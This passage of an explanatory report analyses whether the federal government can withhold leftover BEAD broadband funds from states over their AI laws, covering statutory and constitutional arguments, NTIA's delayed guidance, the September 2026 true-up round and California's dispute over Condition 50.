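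He also argues from the allocation formula, which Congress used to fix each state's share and which also governs the redistribution of unused money. NTIA may reject a wasteful plan and ask for a better one. But if it could also refuse a state all of its remaining money because of an unrelated law, NTIA would in effect be deciding how much each state gets, which Congress had already decided.

The administration's theory also has no obvious limit. McGrail writes that, by the same logic, NTIA could withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, since blockchain applications use the internet too.

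McGrail's argument is the more convincing one, but its strength depends on what a state wants to buy. It is strongest for adoption programs and devices, which Congress listed by name, and weaker for uses that only the sixth item could cover. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, has proposed spending leftover money on AI infrastructure and AI workforce training, according to Fierce Network's *BEAD money still tied Trump's new AI order*. If a state asks for broadband money to build AI facilities, NTIA can fairly ask whether the state's own laws would keep companies from using them.

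Cruz's failed compromise would have added definitions of AI to the BEAD statute and put AI infrastructure on the list of permitted uses. Senators would have had little reason to write those amendments if the existing law already covered AI policy. But courts usually give failed bills little weight, so this argument helps the states only slightly.

McGrail argues that the states should win even if a court finds the statute ambiguous. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". He concedes that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations rather than grants. The Court has a separate rule for grants, based on its reading of the Constitution.

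### The constitutional tests

In the leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Under *Dole*, a funding condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the federal interest in the program, and not require states to violate another part of the Constitution. The financial pressure also must not amount to compulsion. McGrail expects the administration to meet the general welfare requirement and probably the one about violating the Constitution, which leaves notice, relatedness and coercion in question.

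The states' best constitutional argument is that they lacked **clear notice**. A state must be able to see the condition when it decides whether to take the money. The administration can answer that the AI funding notice will spell out the condition before any state accepts leftover funds. McGrail replies that states must be able to find the condition in the statute itself, or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. An NTIA notice is therefore not enough unless Congress gave NTIA the power to write it, which is the question discussed above. The timing also hurts the administration, because NTIA had already committed the money to the states before anyone mentioned AI laws. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts repeated an older warning against surprising states with conditions after they have joined a program.

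**Relation to the program's purpose.** In *Dole* the link was easy to see, because young people who drink and drive make highways more dangerous. Here NTIA would have to show that state AI laws harm broadband. Conway called this "the most interesting legal question" and read the order's requirement for an explanation as an attempt to answer it in advance. Bullock finds the explanation "hard to take seriously", since a law that makes an AI company publish its safety protocols does not stop an internet provider from laying cable. The claim about demand is somewhat stronger, but the penalty is a poor match for it. If SB 53 made AI services worse, customers in Texas would suffer as much as those in California, but only California would lose money.

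NTIA has attached another condition to BEAD money, this one affecting state internet regulations. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that California would give up enforcing such regulations for 14 years by accepting its $1.42 billion construction grant. California took the money but disputes the terms, and still wants to enforce its net neutrality rules and the duty of some carriers to serve every customer in their territory, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). Whether or not it is lawful, this condition concerns how internet providers treat their customers, which is more closely related to the program than laws on AI developers are.

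Even so, relatedness is unlikely to decide a case. Courts have not been strict about it, and McGrail points out that a judge who accepts the link between AI and broadband when reading the statute will probably accept it on this question too.

Coercion is the states' weakest argument. In *NFIB*, the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the program. That money came to more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget. McGrail calculates that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, stands to lose about $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. BEAD's leftover funds would also come only once, while Medicaid money arrives every year. A state could reply that it would lose all of its remaining allocation, whereas South Dakota risked only a twentieth of its highway money. Bullock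 thinks the condition is "arguably" coercive under the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution behind these tests. A court would probably disagree, because 2.8 percent is well below the share at stake in *NFIB*.

### Would a court reach these questions?

States recently won a similar case. The Department of Transportation had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law, and in November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled the requirement unlawful. According to Bullock, the court found that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause.

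A lawsuit over BEAD would be harder to bring. Subsection (o) of the BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states probably could not argue that NTIA acted arbitrarily. Subsection (n) allows challenges only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and requires that court to uphold NTIA's decision unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, which a misreading of the statute need not involve.

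States could argue that a decision beyond NTIA's powers is not made "under this section", so subsection (n) does not apply. Courts sometimes accept that kind of argument, but the Supreme Court described the exception as narrow in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). A constitutional claim has better prospects, because judges are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar such claims. If the states bring a constitutional claim under the clear notice test, they may be able to argue their best statutory point, that Congress never authorized this condition, before a court that might refuse to hear it as a purely statutory claim.

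Levin gave states a "material chance" of overturning the order. He and Conway doubted that many would try, because a lawsuit could hold up hundreds of millions of dollars and states usually accept grant conditions they dislike. Bullock said the prospect of losing the money for several years could discourage some legislatures from passing AI laws, even if the states would eventually win in court.

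## How have states responded, and has any lost money over its AI laws?

No state is known to have lost BEAD money over its AI laws by early December 2026. The Commerce Department had apparently not published its list of onerous AI laws, and NTIA had apparently not issued the AI funding notice that would make states with those laws ineligible. NTIA had not yet let any state, with or without AI laws, spend leftover money on anything but construction.

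### How the guidance slipped

Late in 2025, NTIA said it would have "much more to share" about the leftover money early in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves 9 BEAD Plans, Promises Early 2026 Guidance on Non-Deployment Funds*. Roth did not seem opposed to letting states spend the money. In October she said it "could be a powerful way to advance BEAD's goals" and gave permitting reform as an example, Fierce Network reported.

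NTIA then asked for ideas and scheduled a virtual listening session for February 11, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NTIA Listening Session on the Use of BEAD Funds* (2026). Participants in NTIA's sessions discussed digital literacy, devices and affordability. On March 6, about a week before the guidance was due, Roth said NTIA was "taking additional time to review the comments" so that it would spend the money efficiently. Her statement, as quoted in Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*, did not mention AI. The AI order's deadline for the list and the notice passed five days later.

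On June 30, Roth gave a new date, telling a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer". Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about the AI condition. Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", but that there was "no final decision" on the AI funding notice and that she would not prejudge the review, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Trump's order requires NTIA to issue the notice, so she was presumably talking about its contents. She also promised that the notice would "comply with the law", which commits NTIA to little because the order only requires what federal law allows.

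The guidance released on September 3 covered only additional construction. An NTIA spokesperson said the next day that this was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer, and that guidance on other uses would wait until the agency knew more about the cost of the new construction. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) noted that this could take months.

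There is fairly direct evidence that the AI funding notice had not appeared by early September. Roth testified in June that it was undecided, and Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported on September 3 that NTIA still had to specify which states' AI laws would disqualify them. The Commerce Department very probably has not released its list of condemned state laws either, though the evidence for this is weaker. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the department expected to publish the list by March 11, but no later report describes its contents, and such a list is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

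### Complaints about the delay

Complaints about the freeze came from both parties and began before the AI order. Ten House Democrats asked for an explanation in August 2025. In December, 164 state legislators urged Commerce to release the full amount states had expected, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. They argued that spending on things other than networks was "central to BEAD's mission" because construction depends on permits and trained workers. They also wanted to spend some of the money on AI infrastructure.

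Some people also feared that the administration would send the money back to the Treasury. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, pressed Lutnick at an appropriations hearing in February 2026, and he promised not to rescind the money, Community Networks reported. That promise did not settle whether each state would keep its own share.

In March three Republican senators, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine, wrote to Lutnick and Roth asking for another construction round. Fischer had an interest in the request because Nebraska's plan left most of its allocation unspent. When NTIA agreed in September, she thanked the agency and said she would keep working to let states spend money on other things, such as precision farming technology, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Richard Hudson, the North Carolina Republican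 who chairs the House subcommittee, favored spending some of the money on modern 911 systems.

Pressure on the agencies continued after the September notice. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on September 30 that Collins and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, had led a letter urging Commerce and NTIA to release guidance on the remaining uses. Angus King of Maine, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Mark Warner of Virginia also signed.

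The freeze also affected construction already under way. Bree Maki, who runs Minnesota's broadband office, told Broadband Breakfast that component prices had risen since companies bid in 2025. Her office had asked NTIA to let it use leftover money to increase the grants, and to waive the domestic manufacturing rules for fiber-optic cable. NTIA had not answered by early September.

### Who opposes and who supports the AI condition

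In Congress, mainly Democrats openly objected to the AI condition. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to NTIA on March 10, the day before the order's deadline. He argued that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and do not let NTIA impound the money "in full or on a state-by-state basis". He also warned that NTIA could tie up the program in years of litigation.

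Matsui made a similar argument at the June hearing. She said Congress passed the infrastructure law to connect people and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She is co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the AI order.

According to press accounts, the Republican senators' letters asked for guidance and for more permitted uses. Senators could ask for that without opposing the president's order, and their silence on the AI condition does not mean they support it. Most of their party had voted to delete Cruz's version of the condition in 2025.

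The condition's visible supporters are mostly federal officials. A photograph published with the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) shows Cruz and Lutnick standing beside Trump as he displays the signed order. Governor Landry's plan to spend Louisiana's leftover money on AI fits the administration's goals, but that is different from endorsing a penalty for other states. Levin, the telecommunications analyst, thought the penalty could hurt the AI industry. He told investors that other states were probably considering plans like Landry's, so a fight over the money could "slow, rather than accelerate" construction the industry wants.

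### Have states changed their AI laws?

States kept regulating AI after the order. Six months later, in June 2026, Levy found that state regulation was increasing, with bills on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of AI-caused catastrophes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also described growing state regulation in a report announced on December 1 (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

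The new bills were narrower than earlier ones. Levy connects the change with governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked broader bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. Governors could have that concern without any threat to their broadband money, so the narrower bills aren't necessarily a response to the order.

Colorado is the most plausible example of a state that gave way to federal pressure. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the state had repealed the algorithmic discrimination law that Trump criticized in his AI order, though a federal proposal still singled the law out. No one has shown that broadband money was a reason for the repeal. Colorado also risked a lawsuit regardless of BEAD, because the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

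There is better evidence that BEAD money affected a California bill, but that bill was about broadband prices. Tasha Boerner, a Democratic assemblywoman, proposed requiring internet providers to offer a $15 plan. She withdrew the bill after the 2025 rewrite, saying the new BEAD rules had put $1.86 billion, California's whole allocation, at risk, according to a report on longform.social. Community Networks' *Affordability Law Whodunnit Gets Less Mysterious, But Murkiness Remains* reports that NTIA later said a state may not require a specific price for BEAD's low-cost plan, even if its own law demands one. Legislators writing AI bills have no comparable rule to check them against.

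No state is known to have sued over the AI condition. One reason may be that courts usually require a concrete injury, which a state would struggle to show before NTIA issued the notice or turned down a request because of an AI law. The administration was already defending a lawsuit in December 2025 over its cancellation of Digital Equity Act grants, Fierce Network reported, but those grants come from a separate program in the 2021 law.

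### The September 2026 notice

NTIA released the first part of the leftover money through the Supplemental Deployment Policy Notice of September 3, 2026. States may use this money to build networks to homes and businesses that were not eligible in the 2025 bidding and still lack service. Some of these locations lost their expected network when a provider defaulted on another federal or state program. In other cases, a provider had wrongly reported that it served the location, or the FCC had changed its maps.

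NTIA calls this a "true-up" round. It limits what each state can spend:

spending limit = average cost per location in the state's approved plan × number of newly eligible locations

NTIA's tentative count for New Mexico, for example, was about 4,500 locations. At the national average of about $4,800, that would allow $21.6 million.

The limit may be too low. It is based on the 2025 bids, and Michael Santorelli, director of the Advanced Communications Law and Policy Institute at New York Law School, told StateScoop that inflation, labor and shortages of materials were raising costs. The law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Nation’s Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round* also warns of a possible shortfall. A state can ask for more only in "extraordinary circumstances", after it has considered the cheapest technologies. That will probably favor satellite companies again, because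 the bidding follows the 2025 rules.

NTIA meant to send states their lists of locations on the day of the notice. It then waited for newer FCC coverage data, and Arkansas's broadband director, Glen Howie, said in October that the lists might not come until November, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*. States had them by November 12, Neenan (2026), in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, reported. If the schedule runs from that date and everyone uses all the time allowed, it looks like this:

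| Step | Time allowed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| State reviews NTIA's list | 30 days | December 12, 2026 |
| State publishes its corrected list | 7 days | December 19, 2026 |
| Providers, local governments and nonprofits challenge locations | 30 days | January 18, 2027 |
| State decides the challenges | 30 days | February 17, 2027 |
| NTIA approves the list and sets the spending limit | No deadline reported | Unknown |
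| State holds the bidding | 90 days | May 18, 2027, plus NTIA's time |
| NTIA reviews the results | 90 days | August 16, 2027, plus NTIA's time |

Challengers can remove only locations that already have service or will get it under an existing plan, and they cannot add any, according to the law firm Lerman Senter (2026). This restriction matters because the notice refers almost entirely to unserved locations. Jeff Lopez, who heads New Mexico's broadband office, was "cautiously optimistic" but hoped that underserved locations would qualify too. Washington State reported about 1,000 underserved locations that the new round would leave out (Saxena, 2026, *Four State Broadband Directors Say BEAD's 'True-Up' Round Won't Finish the Job*).

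An official from another state told Broadband Breakfast anonymously that they did not think the notice covered places where a BEAD winner had refused to sign its contract. A state would then have to bid out those places separately, even though a larger combined project might attract more companies.

Estimates of the round's cost differ. An NTIA slide deck put the number of new locations at about 477,000, which would cost about $2.3 billion at the national average cost per location. ACLP initially estimated roughly 1.1 million locations and a cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Its researchers also calculated that NTIA could make about $5.3 billion available if underserved locations qualified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. Even the highest estimate would leave almost $12 billion of the $21 billion without an approved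 use.

The September notice apparently carries no AI condition. Lerman Senter mentions none in its summary of the terms, and Broadband Breakfast reported that NTIA had left the exclusion of states with onerous AI laws to later guidance. California can therefore take part on the same terms as a state with no AI laws. The AI order makes states ineligible only for "non-deployment funds", and the new round funds deployment. Money spent on the new round is no longer available for NTIA to withhold over an AI law.

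NTIA plans to decide on other uses after it knows the cost, which could push the AI decision into 2027 as well. It will not have final spending limits before about February if states use all their time, or bids before about May. The AI order does not require NTIA to wait that long, so it could issue the AI funding notice sooner.

### Condition 50 and California's choice

NTIA has already put a different condition on state laws into its grant agreements. Condition 50, added to BEAD's general terms in November 2025, bars a state from enforcing laws on the rates, terms or conditions of broadband service against providers that receive BEAD money. It covers rules on affordability, sharing networks with competitors, and net neutrality, which requires providers to treat all websites and apps equally. According to Dayen, the ban protects a funded provider throughout the state for 14 years, including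 at homes that BEAD did not help connect, and applies to laws the state passes later.

California had the most to lose by accepting the grant terms. Community Networks reports that the state has the country's strongest net neutrality law and had made $20 plans for low-income customers a condition of two mergers, Charter with Cox and Verizon with Frontier. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, about 11 times the grant. This is an upper estimate from an opponent of the terms.

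California's grant shrank while the state waited for approval. Its December 2025 plan called for spending $1.58 billion on 338,564 locations. The plan NTIA approved in August 2026 called for spending $1.42 billion on 270,571, according to Fierce Network. NTIA sent formal notice of the award on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1 to accept it. Consumer groups and telecommunications lawyers urged him to refuse.

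On November 3 the California Public Utilities Commission announced that it had accepted the state's BEAD money. California was the last state to do so, according to Johnson (2026) in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The commission also sent the Commerce Department a letter saying that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days after the announcement, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave the letter little weight.

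Condition 50 gave Newsom a written term to decide on by a deadline. The sum at stake was known and would pay for networks to 270,000 homes and businesses. The AI condition puts less money at risk, about $440 million in California before administrative costs, and no state has yet had to choose between that money and an AI law.

California's letter did not resolve its dispute with NTIA over Condition 50. The condition will be tested if the state enforces its net neutrality law or a price rule against a provider that receives BEAD money. That would be hard to avoid for 14 years, because Comcast, AT&T and Verizon are all due to receive BEAD money in California.
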